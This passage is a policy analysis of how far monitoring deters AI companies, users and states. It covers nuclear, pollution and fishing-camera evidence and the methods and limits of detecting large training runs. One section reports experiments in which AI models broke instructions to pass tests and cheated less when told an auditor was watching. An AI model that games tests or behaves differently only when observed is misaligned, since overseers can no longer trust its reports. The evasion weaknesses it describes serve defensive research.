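The table shows how far the conditions for deterrence hold for each party that AI monitoring would cover. Nobody has measured how well monitoring would deter any of them, so the last column is a judgement.

| Party | How it plans | What it can lose | Can a penalty reach it? | Deterrable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | Months ahead, with lawyers | Revenue, staff, access to chips | Yes, wherever they do business | Mostly |
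| Small developers | Ahead, but often without legal advice | The company, which may own little | Only up to what they own | Partly |
| Criminal users | They compare services by cost and risk | An account, sometimes their freedom | Rarely, if they are abroad or use a false name | From using one service, but less from the crime |
| Ideologically driven attackers | Sometimes for years | Freedom or life, which some will give up | Yes, but they may not care | Hardly |
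| States | Over years, often in secret | Trade, chip supplies, security | Only through other states | Sometimes |

A large company is more likely to get caught because hundreds of employees might know about a forbidden training run, and any of them could report it. But large companies can still break the rules. Volkswagen had a great deal to lose when it fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests. Monitoring also can't deter a company that sees nothing wrong with what it is doing. If managers believe their model is safe, they won't expect a penalty for a disaster they think will never happen.

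Ideologically driven attackers may accept prison, so the threat of arrest or a longer sentence may not deter them. But they do care whether the attack works, so a provider that is likely to block their requests may put them off using its model.

States answer mainly to other states. A state that depends on imported chips could lose its supply, while a state that makes its own chips or has a veto at the UN Security Council has much less to fear.

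### Very large gains

A thief who breaks into a car might gain $100. A company that got far ahead of its rivals by ignoring a limit on training could gain billions, so a penalty has to be far larger or more certain to deter it. If a forbidden training run would earn the company $10 billion and it sees a 20% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $50 billion to deter it. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, which wouldn't deter this company even if it were certain to pay.

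Stopping the run helps more than raising the fine slightly. If the largest realistic fine is $2 billion, the fine alone can't deter the company, even if it is certain to be caught, because the gain is $10 billion. If the authorities would also shut down the run before it earned anything, the company would be deterred if it thought its chance of being caught was above 83% (10 divided by 12), but few monitoring schemes could make detection that likely.

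Most violations would bring far smaller gains than this. A company that files an incident report late may gain only by avoiding some embarrassment, and a modest fine could outweigh that.

### Offenders who cannot pay

Small developers raise a different problem, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). An injurer is judgment-proof if it owns less than the damages a court would order it to pay. If an accident would cause harm *h*, a precaution that lowers its chance by Δp is worth Δp × h to society. An injurer whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* saves only Δp × y, because it can't lose more than it owns.

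For example, suppose a start-up worth $20 million could spend $1 million on safety tests that would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The tests would save society $50 million on average. They would save the start-up only $100,000, so it has no financial reason to run them. Higher court-awarded damages wouldn't change this, since the start-up already stands to lose everything.

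The same limit weakens fines for deliberate violations. In the earlier example, a company that stood to gain $50 million and faced a $200 million penalty held back if it thought the chance of punishment was above 25%. If the company owned only $20 million before the violation, a court could take at most $70 million, including the gain, and the threshold would rise to 71%. If the company had already paid the gain out to its owners and the court couldn't recover it from them, the company would lose less than it had gained even if punishment were certain.

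Shavell also pointed out that judgment-proof injurers engage in too much dangerous activity and have little reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover damages they would otherwise escape. Remedies include requiring insurance or a minimum level of assets, and enforcing safety rules before any harm occurs. Shavell's earlier article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), treated inability to pay as a main reason to regulate in advance rather than rely only on lawsuits. For AI, this reasoning favours checks before a training run starts.

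A large enough catastrophe would make even the richest company judgment-proof, because it couldn't compensate millions of victims. If the disaster also disabled courts and governments, nobody could impose a penalty. A company that foresaw this would have no reason to fear punishment for the worst outcomes, although concern for its own survival would still give it a reason to avoid them.

A late investigation can still prevent a robber's next robbery, but it can't undo an irreversible disaster.

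### Few companies, visible hardware and slow training runs

AI monitoring has some advantages over street cameras. In Medellín each operator watched 69 cameras, and any passer-by might have been a thief. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so a regulator could assign several inspectors to each company. The inspectors would also know whom to question if something went wrong. The hardware is large and stays in one place, but inspectors may not be able to tell reliably what it is doing.

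The biggest advantage of monitoring AI compute over monitoring streets may be that officials have more time to respond. A street robbery takes a minute or two, and police in Montevideo needed about five minutes to arrive. A large training run can last for months, so officials could spend a week checking a suspicion and another week getting a court order, and still stop the run.

Nuclear inspectors already plan around this kind of delay. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, bases its requirements for timely detection on how long a state would need to turn material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists this time as seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months for the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.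 Material that a state could convert quickly therefore needs more frequent checks.

An AI regulator could make a similar calculation. Suppose a forbidden run takes 60 days and inspectors visit every 90 days on a published schedule. A developer could start the day after one visit and finish about a month before the next. If the same number of visits came at random times, the chance of at least one during the run would be about 49%. Monthly visits would always catch the run, if inspectors recognised it.

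The time available to respond shrinks as computing clusters grow. A training run that occupies 10,000 H100 chips for almost four months would take about 12 days on 100,000. Other offences happen so fast that a slow response works no better than it does against street robbery. A thief might copy a finished model within hours, and a user can get a dangerous answer from a chatbot in seconds.

### Do nuclear inspections deter anyone?

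Nuclear safeguards are the model for many proposals to monitor AI internationally. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the safeguards' official objective, which is the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons or unknown purposes, and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". For highly enriched uranium, a significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

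The IAEA expects better detection to increase deterrence, but its glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". Another IAEA publication describes deterrence as relevant in "very few cases, if any". Most states that accept inspections probably never planned to build a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence that inspections deterred them.

Iran is a more informative case. Its 2015 nuclear deal let inspectors use seals, cameras, sensors and daily visits, according to CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026). Iran kept to the deal's access rules and its limits on declared uranium until mid-2019, about a year after the United States withdrew. In July 2019 inspectors reported that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium had passed the limit. Iran must have known they would notice, but with American sanctions back in force, it had much less to lose by breaking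 the limits.

### Cameras that inspectors could not watch

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the nuclear deal's extra monitoring measures. Under a compromise described in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the cameras kept recording and Iran let the agency service them every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. Inspectors would see the recordings only if Iran returned to the deal, and could then check them against Iran's declarations of what it had produced in the meantime.

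The arrangement could help a later investigation, but it couldn't interrupt anything, and it was fragile. In June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. Iran didn't allow replacement cameras until December, and the IAEA could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

On 8 June 2022, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the additional equipment, including 27 cameras, had to be removed. Inspectors began removing the cameras the next day and sealed the existing recordings in storage. Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022) reports that "forty-something" other cameras stayed in place. The IAEA said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the gap in monitoring lasted no more than three to four weeks. The Iran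 Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"* reports that IAEA director general Rafael Grossi warned that without the cameras it would be "anybody's guess" what Iran was doing.

The United States and Israel bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let IAEA inspectors back into them, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The agency still cannot account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against this and could veto any action by the Council.

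Iran's case fits one finding from the camera research, that seeing an offence achieves little unless someone can respond. Inspectors noticed that Iran had passed the limits, and they knew exactly when the cameras came down. Other states eventually responded with pressure and then bombs, but that left the inspectors knowing less about the uranium than before. Former officials quoted by CNN think the IAEA itself sometimes played down problems to avoid a confrontation.

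The case differs from street crime because Iran controlled the monitoring. A robber can't have the city's cameras taken down or keep the recordings himself, but an AI company that stores its own logs, or a state that hosts the data centres, could do much the same as Iran did.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

American air-pollution rules allow a much better test of how organisations respond to monitoring. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses 13 years of satellite data from a period when many official monitors measured fine particles only one day in six, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. It compares air quality around these monitors on the days when they ran and the days when they didn't. Nothing else that affects pollution should follow a six-day cycle, so the comparison works much like an experiment.

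Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% in counties where recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and it almost disappeared when the same counties had recently had clean air. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors that had run every sixth day once they closed.

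Some of the response seems to have come from local governments, which risk losing federal money for roads if their area fails the standard. Cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less on days when a monitor was running. The gaps also tended to be larger in places with many wood-product factories, which often run below capacity and can more easily cut production for a day.

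Zou found that polluters cut back on the one day in six when the monitors ran and returned to normal on the other five, rather than polluting more to make up for it. Monitoring every day might therefore reduce pollution all week, although the study can't show that polluters could keep up their one-day cuts. By an official estimate from 1993, a daily monitor cost about $41,000 a year to run, and one that ran every sixth day cost about $21,000. Switching all of the roughly 600 six-day sites to daily monitoring would have cost an extra $12 million or so a year.

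An organisation that runs its own monitor can also switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether more than 1,300 monitors run by local governments tended to stop working when those same governments forecast bad air. They found clusters of monitors with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas, but most places apparently didn't cheat in this way. Laws that rely on AI companies to report on themselves create the same temptation, and regulators have no equivalent of satellite pollution data to check the companies' incident reports against.

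### Cameras on fishing boats

Fishing crews in New Zealand must report the seabirds and other protected animals they catch by accident. The government can put observers on boats to check, but in small-boat fisheries near the coast observers have often covered less than 5% of the fishing. A trial that began in October 2016 put cameras on boats that fish for snapper and bluenose with long lines of hooks, and reviewers watched the footage afterwards.

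Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham (2020), in *Increased fisher-reporting of seabird captures during an electronic-monitoring trial*, compared how many seabird captures crews reported with and without cameras. On the snapper boats in the trial, reports roughly doubled with cameras, from 0.0044 to 0.0089 birds per thousand hooks. After allowing for season, vessel and other differences, they estimated that cameras raised reporting by a factor of 1.6 within the trial fleet, or 2.2 when they included boats outside the trial.

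Skippers volunteered for the trial, so others might have responded differently. But similar changes followed when New Zealand made cameras compulsory on part of its fleet. By April 2024, crews were reporting 3.5 times as many albatross encounters and 6.8 times as many dolphin captures as between 2018 and the cameras' installation, according to Newsroom's *Govt urged to protect seabirds on the brink of extinction* (2024). When 127 boats had cameras, RNZ (2024) reported that the volume of unwanted fish crews said they had thrown back had risen by 46%. These figures lack a comparison group, and a real rise in captures could explain part of the increases. Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham also mention an increase in Australia, which Emery, Noriega and colleagues studied in *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (2019).

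The figures reflect how honestly crews reported dead birds, not how many birds died. Someone who didn't know about the cameras might conclude that the boats had become more dangerous to birds, just as cameras in Cambridge seemed to raise crime because more of it reached police records. A regulator that started checking AI companies' logs should likewise expect reported incidents to rise at first, which could be a sign that the checks work.

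The boat cameras also show that passive recording can work, although it did little to prevent street crime. This is probably because street footage has to identify a stranger, while boat footage only has to show whether a known crew told the truth. The crew can't predict which parts a reviewer will compare with its report, so it is safer to report everything. Most large AI companies are also known, and their reports could be checked against recordings in the same way.

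### AI models that are told about an auditor

An AI model can itself break the rules while working on a task, and two experiments in 2026 tested whether monitoring changes how often this happens.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested five models on 20 small programming tasks. Each task came with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass all five only by breaking the rules. In half of the 600 attempts, a notice told the model that a human auditor would review every change it made to a file.

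The notice lowered the odds of cheating by 40%, but the result was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.093). The models responded very differently:

| Model | Cheated without notice | Cheated with notice |
|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% |
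| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% |

When DeepSeek and Qwen cheated, their written reasoning mentioned the risk of detection far more often if they had seen the notice. Ozer and Nti ran a further 280 attempts without the notice but with an added sentence saying that the instructions took priority over the tests. None of the seven models cheated in those attempts.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models that could use software tools to look up sensitive data, such as patient records. Users tried to get the models to retrieve off-limits data. The models attempted forbidden actions about as often with no monitoring, with silent logging, and with a system that blocked forbidden requests. But when the models had neutral instructions, blocking reduced the share of cases in which personal data reached the user by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

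Cartagena and Teixeira describe this as no detectable deterrent. But they never told the models about the monitoring, and a model could discover the blocking only when one of its requests was refused. The test could also have missed a deterrent effect smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points.

### Which camera findings carry over

Of the findings about street crime, the importance of responding to what monitoring detects applies best to companies, states and AI models. Police in Newark achieved little until patrol cars answered directly to the camera operators, and inspectors in Iran could report violations but not stop them. With AI models, blocking a forbidden action worked when silently logging it did not. Training runs take a long time, which makes a response easier to organise, but someone still needs the authority and the will to act while a run is under way.

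Cameras prevented planned theft better than sudden violence, which is encouraging for the monitoring of companies, because companies tend to plan. But a company that plans carefully will also look for gaps in the monitoring. American cities, for example, seem to have studied the schedule of pollution monitors. People in drunken fights don't study a camera's schedule, so predictable inspections are a bigger weakness against companies than against most street offenders.

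Passive recording has worked poorly against street crime. That finding also applies to anonymous AI users, but probably not to licensed companies that a regulator can identify and punish. Even with those companies, recording helps only if the regulator holds a copy of the records and sometimes reads them. In Iran, inspectors neither held a copy of the sealed footage nor viewed it.

Bluffs like those that may have worked in Medellín seem unlikely to work against large companies. A company can hire former officials, read the regulator's budget and work out how many inspections the regulator can afford, whereas a burglar has to learn the real risk of being caught by trial and error.

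The average fall in crime, roughly 10%, does not apply to AI monitoring at all. It comes from thousands of small offences by people whom cameras affect to different degrees, while the worst AI risks may depend on a handful of developers, attackers and states. Those most willing to cause a disaster are probably also the hardest to deter, so monitoring could change how nearly every company behaves and still leave much of the risk.

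## How reliably can large AI training runs be detected?

Researchers can tell training from other work on a single AI chip with about 97% accuracy, and in simulations they can detect a large training run by metering a whole data centre's power supply. They have not yet tested such a meter on a real data centre full of AI chips, and detection is less reliable when the operator tries to hide the run. Finding an undeclared data centre is a separate problem, and there is much less evidence on it.

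### Declared and undeclared data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what an outside verifier would have to check, using a framework adapted from one the IAEA uses for nuclear material. Companies and states would first declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. A group counts as large if it has thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

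In declared data centres, the verifier has to confirm that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. The verifier also has to confirm that nobody owns an undeclared large data centre or an undeclared, scattered collection of chips.

A developer who wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose a verifier would catch 95% of forbidden runs in declared data centres but only 30% in undeclared ones. A developer who knew this would build in secret if it could afford to. The overall detection rate would then be about 30%, and better meters in declared data centres wouldn't raise it.

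The table shows the main methods and how far each has got.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for chip-hours | Whether enough chip time is left over for a large run | False entries in the records | Cloud companies have billing records, mostly without outside checks |
| Re-running declared work | Whether the declared work took place | Work that nobody declared | Research stage |
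| Power metering | A pattern of power use typical of training | What the model is for, and how much computation it took | Tests on single chips and in simulation |
| Limits on links between chips | Heavy traffic between groups of chips | Training within one group | Small prototypes |
| Monitoring built into chips | What kind of work each chip does | Anything, if the operator can alter the readings | Basic counters exist, but not tamper-resistant ones |
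| Satellites and intelligence | Large buildings, heat, suspicious purchases | Small or scattered sites | Governments already have the tools |

### Accounting for chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 108 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If the verifier can confirm what the chips did for 90% of that time, 10.8 million chip-hours remain unexplained.

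At the H100's peak speed, those hours could supply about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below California's 10^26. If the same gap recurred for three quarters, the total would also pass California's threshold. Real training runs fall short of peak speed, but a verifier has to allow for the worst case.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that it is hard to show that the remaining chip time is too little for a violation. Each cloud company also has records only of its own customers, so a developer could stay below a threshold by splitting a run between several companies. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* concludes that cloud companies could probably detect this. A game-theoretic analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, is more cautious about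 relying on compute alone and, according to Ansari's summary, recommends combining detection with other measures, such as identity checks on customers.

### Re-running a sample of the work

An operator can falsify its records, so a verifier needs a way to test them, such as repeating some of the work. During training, the developer saves a snapshot of the model's parameters at regular intervals and notes which data it used in between. The verifier picks an interval at random, starts from the snapshot at the beginning of that interval, repeats the calculation with the same data and checks that the result matches the next snapshot.

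The sample can be quite small. If 5% of the intervals were false and re-running always exposed a false one, a sample of 60 would catch the developer about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

Re-running would not always expose a false interval. Chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so the verifier has to accept small differences. Baker and colleagues also list the unsolved problem of spotting data and code designed to pass a partial re-run.

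The verifier also needs its own chips to re-run the work. The developer has to trust that this cluster won't leak its model, and the verifier has to trust the cluster's results. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" between rival states. Even a perfect re-run would not reveal work that the operator left out of its records.

### Listening for training in the power supply

A power meter could reveal undeclared training because power use rises and falls regularly during training. In each step, which takes roughly a second, thousands of chips calculate at high power and then exchange their results at lower power. Running a finished model for users, called inference, lacks this regular pattern because requests arrive and finish at different times.

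*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data. Each five-minute recording included one large job, which took 90% of the computing power, and eight small training jobs in the background. The large job was training in half of the recordings and inference in the other half.

The beat of a real training run speeds up and slows down, for instance when chips overheat or network links become congested. A standard test that looks for one fixed beat detected 98% of the runs with a steady beat but only 23% when the beat varied by 0.4 cycles a second. Kimpson and colleagues instead used Viterbi tracking, a method from sonar that follows a beat as it slowly changes. With the alarm threshold set so that 1% of recordings without a training run would trigger it, the tracker detected between 96% and 100% of the training runs, depending on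 how much the beat varied.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A billing meter that reports hourly totals would be useless for this purpose.

Operators can lower the detection rate by disguising a run, but the most effective disguise in the study nearly doubled the computation needed to train a small model.

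### Three false alarms a day

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute observation, an innocent data centre would set off about three false alarms a day (288 observations × 0.01 = 2.88), or roughly 1,050 a year. A verifier watching 140 data centres, the estimated number above 100 megawatts in 2023, would get about 400 a day. Inspectors who received that many might well stop investigating them, much as some of Newark's camera operators gave up reporting incidents.

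This is why Kimpson and colleagues also judge whole runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Their test combines the evidence from successive observations. Each observation gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of innocent observations that look at least as much like training. The test converts each p-value into a multiplier:

multiplier = 1 / (2√p)

The test converts each p-value into a multiplier, multiplies these together as they come in, and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A p-value of 0.25 gives a multiplier of 1, a p-value of 0.01 gives 5, and one near 1 gives about a half. One odd observation can't raise the alarm by itself, because the largest possible multiplier in the study was about 35, but five p-values of 0.01 in a row can, since 5^5 is 3,125.

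In 2,000 simulated days of innocent activity, this test raised three false alarms. If a verifier restarted it every day at 140 data centres, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 51 false alarms a year, or one a week, which is few enough for inspectors to investigate each one properly.

The stricter test takes longer, but the delay matters little for a run that lasts months. Even when runs used the disguise that worked best over a full day, the test detected 87% of them within that day.

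These rates apply only if innocent work looks like the simulated inference. Some innocent work is periodic, such as a scientific program that repeats the same cycle or a service that sends requests to a model at regular intervals. Kimpson and colleagues tested three more elaborate detectors on five kinds of load that resembled training but weren't, and each detector flagged at least 97% of the recordings of every kind. A data centre with such work could trigger alarms almost constantly. The verifier would need to learn each site's normal patterns or send someone to inspect it.

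### What a simulation can establish

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured false-positive rates for power-based detection of training. He thought regulators would need those rates before basing decisions on the method. The simulation provides a false-positive rate, but it wasn't measured in a real data centre.

A simulation can show whether a detector works if data centres behave as the model assumes, what kind of meter it needs, and how much it could be improved. Kimpson and colleagues compared their tracker with an approximation of the best possible test, which used information no real verifier would have. That test caught every run, so the tracker's few misses were due to its own limitations rather than a lack of information in the signal.

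The test can't show that real data centres behave like the model. The simulated training is based on published measurements of how power rises and falls during real runs. But Kimpson and colleagues devised the simulated inference themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings, partly because companies keep measurements of whole data centres private. A false alarm in this test means mistaking inference for training, so the false-alarm rate depends on the simulated inference, which is the less certain half of the model.

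The 1% figure is also imprecise within the simulation. Most of the tests used a threshold set so that no more than two of 200 innocent recordings would exceed it. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily be 2%, which would mean about six false alarms a day at each site.

### Measurements on real chips

Two other studies measured power use on real hardware, though only on one chip at a time. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of activity. Their software sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it. It detected some disguised training less reliably until the researchers added a rule to look for a brief dip in power at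 the end of each training step.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a monitor to recognize permitted work and flag everything else. This avoids the need to guess how somebody might disguise a training run. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among inference on the test day, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

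This false-alarm rate comes from a real chip, so it partly fills the gap that Ansari identified. But one alarm is too few for a precise estimate, and the model tested had only 168 million parameters, far fewer than the most capable models.

If every chip in a cluster of 10,000 raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would get more than 1,100 an hour. It could ignore most of them, because a large training run would set off alarms on thousands of chips at once. A software update that changed how every chip handled requests would be harder to distinguish from a training run, since it could also set off thousands of alarms together.

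The monitor's accuracy depends on its recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the alarm sounded 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A verifier would notice that. But if the recordings contain forbidden training, the monitor can miss later training without raising any false alarms that would expose the fault.

### How much computation took place?

A meter that detects training doesn't reveal whether the run was above a legal threshold. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who also ran the data-centre simulation, examined how much hidden computation a power reading could rule out. Using measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, they found that in the worst case the reading could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips perform some kinds of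 arithmetic faster than others.

Meters seem to work much better when the verifier also re-runs the declared work under known conditions. With the strictest set of checks, the most hidden computation that the verifier could fail to exclude fell to 5.9% of capacity. In a data centre with 50,000 H100 chips, that would still be about 2.3 × 10^25 operations over a quarter, more than twice the EU threshold, though a real operator might not manage to hide that much.

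### Limiting the links between chips

A verifier could make training impractical, rather than try to recognise it, by limiting communication between groups of chips. Groups that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data at every step, whereas groups that run copies of a finished model barely need to communicate with one another.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much data a group of chips must send and receive to train DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, and to answer users' questions with it. Training requires more than 100 gigabytes a second if each step takes ten seconds. A group of 72 chips answering questions needs about one megabyte a second, roughly 100,000 times less.

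A prototype built from two servers with two A100 chips each showed a similar gap between training and inference traffic. Training produced about one gigabyte a second of traffic between the servers in one test and two to three in others, while text, image and video generation all stayed below one megabyte a second. A hard limit at that level would have stopped the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Such a limit interrupts training without anyone having to respond, a feature most camera schemes lacked.

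Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so a real scheme would need an exception for that. The limit suits only data centres whose owners have agreed not to do large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and slow links to everything else. Such a group could still train a small model or adapt an existing one.

The larger threat is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. One method cut traffic between the servers about a hundredfold in the prototype, though Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the limit still worked. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. A limit that works today may therefore need to become stricter, until it interferes with inference.

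### Monitoring built into chips

Nvidia's chips already report their power use, temperature, memory use and other readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. When no runs were disguised, it wrongly flagged 3.06% of the runs that weren't training. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises, which were of kinds the software had not learned to recognise.

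The method's usefulness depends on who controls the chips. A cloud company can read these figures from its own hardware, and customers who rent the chips normally can't alter them, so cloud companies could use the method now to check on customers. But an operator that owns its chips could feed false readings to an inspector, much as it could falsify its records.

Tamper-resistant chips would solve this problem, and they could keep logs of the code they ran or count their operations. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give the smallest margins of error of any method. But the verifier would have to trust whoever designed and made the chips, and operators might have to replace the chips they already own. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a full system, and that the system would take another four years to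 spread widely enough. If they started now, it would be ready in 2032 at the earliest.

Some of the necessary technology is already in use. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, that used security features in chips to test a model confidentially. Testing one model for safety is a much smaller job than monitoring every chip in a data centre for months.

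### Finding data centres nobody declared

Satellite images can show large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared sensors can detect waste heat. These signs are reasons to investigate a site, but other industrial buildings also get hot and use a lot of power. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. The success rate of such searches is also hard to estimate, because nobody can count the secret data centres they missed.

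Scher and Thiergart think tracking the chips is more promising. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, whereas a developer could spread its chips over many ordinary-looking buildings. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install security cameras to make sure none left. This needs no new technology, but states would have to let the inspectors in and leave the cameras running, which Iran stopped doing.

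Chip tracking has to be very thorough to detect large training runs reliably. If a registry covers five million chips and accounts for 99% of them, 50,000 are missing. If those were all H100s and had one owner, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days at peak speed. In practice, they would probably belong to many owners, and some would be broken or lost.

A server at a known location could also help to prove where a chip is, by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method could show that a chip had left a permitted region, but it can't identify the building. It also depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who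 extracted that key could fake the chip's location.

People may be the best source of information about a secret site. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, points out that a large hidden network would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of machines. If 200 people knew about a forbidden run and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. If careful hiring cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report would fall to 18%. A state that can threaten its employees' families might reduce it further, so whistleblowers are likely to be more useful against companies than against governments.

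## What do identity checks and monitoring of AI use achieve?

Identity checks make it harder to rent large amounts of compute under a false name. In finance, though, many firms have skipped the checks, and customers have hidden behind companies with genuine papers. AI companies have stopped attacks by monitoring their users, but often only after the attackers had stolen data. Blocking a dangerous request is faster than reviewing logs later. Some companies now also withhold their models' riskiest abilities until customers prove their identity.

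### How a KYC scheme for compute would work

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose checks only for customers who use more than a set number of operations. They suggest starting at the number used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million, so the checks would cover only a handful of developers at first. The government would review the threshold regularly. Cloud companies can work out each customer's total from billing records.

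Egan and Heim recommend warnings when a customer reaches, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold were 2 × 10^25 operations, a customer running 10,000 H100s at peak speed would trigger the first warning after about 12 days and reach the threshold after 23. The provider would have 11 days to complete its checks, and would cut off the customer if the customer hadn't passed by then.

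The provider would collect the customer's registration papers and the names of its directors. It would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it, and check all this information against government registries. The customer would describe in general terms what it wanted the compute for. If the customer said it would run a finished model but its chips seemed to be training a new one, the provider would investigate.

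Providers would report only customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. These might include companies that are on a sanctions list, have unexplained funding, or want far more compute than leading models need. Providers would keep a record of each approval and refusal for investigators, and the government could order them to suspend a customer. Egan and Heim consider this more precise than a ban on chip exports, because a provider can end cloud access at any time, while nobody can recall a chip after delivery.

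Egan and Heim acknowledge the limits described earlier, such as small models that are dangerous despite using little compute. They also note that providers would have to share information to catch a customer who splits a project between them, and that this sharing might breach antitrust law.

### Which parts have become law

The United States has adopted parts of this scheme, mostly to keep chips from China. The Commerce Department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) came closest to the full scheme. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' owners, keep the records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used, and report large training runs. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June that cloud providers still had "no binding obligation to verify their customers".

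American export rules didn't cover remote use of chips either. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

That changed on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including who owns or controls them (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions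 on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

The rule's threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H100s, which would need five months at peak speed to perform 10^25 operations. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind, but only those from the listed countries, so an American or French company could rent a hundred times as much computing power without triggering it.

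Another rule, in the Federal Register (2026), allows some chip exports to China if the recipient uses "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. The recipient would be checking its own customers, so the rule relies on the honesty of a company that the United States may have little power to inspect. The Remote Access Security Act would bring cloud access in general under export controls. It had passed the House by June 2026, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*.

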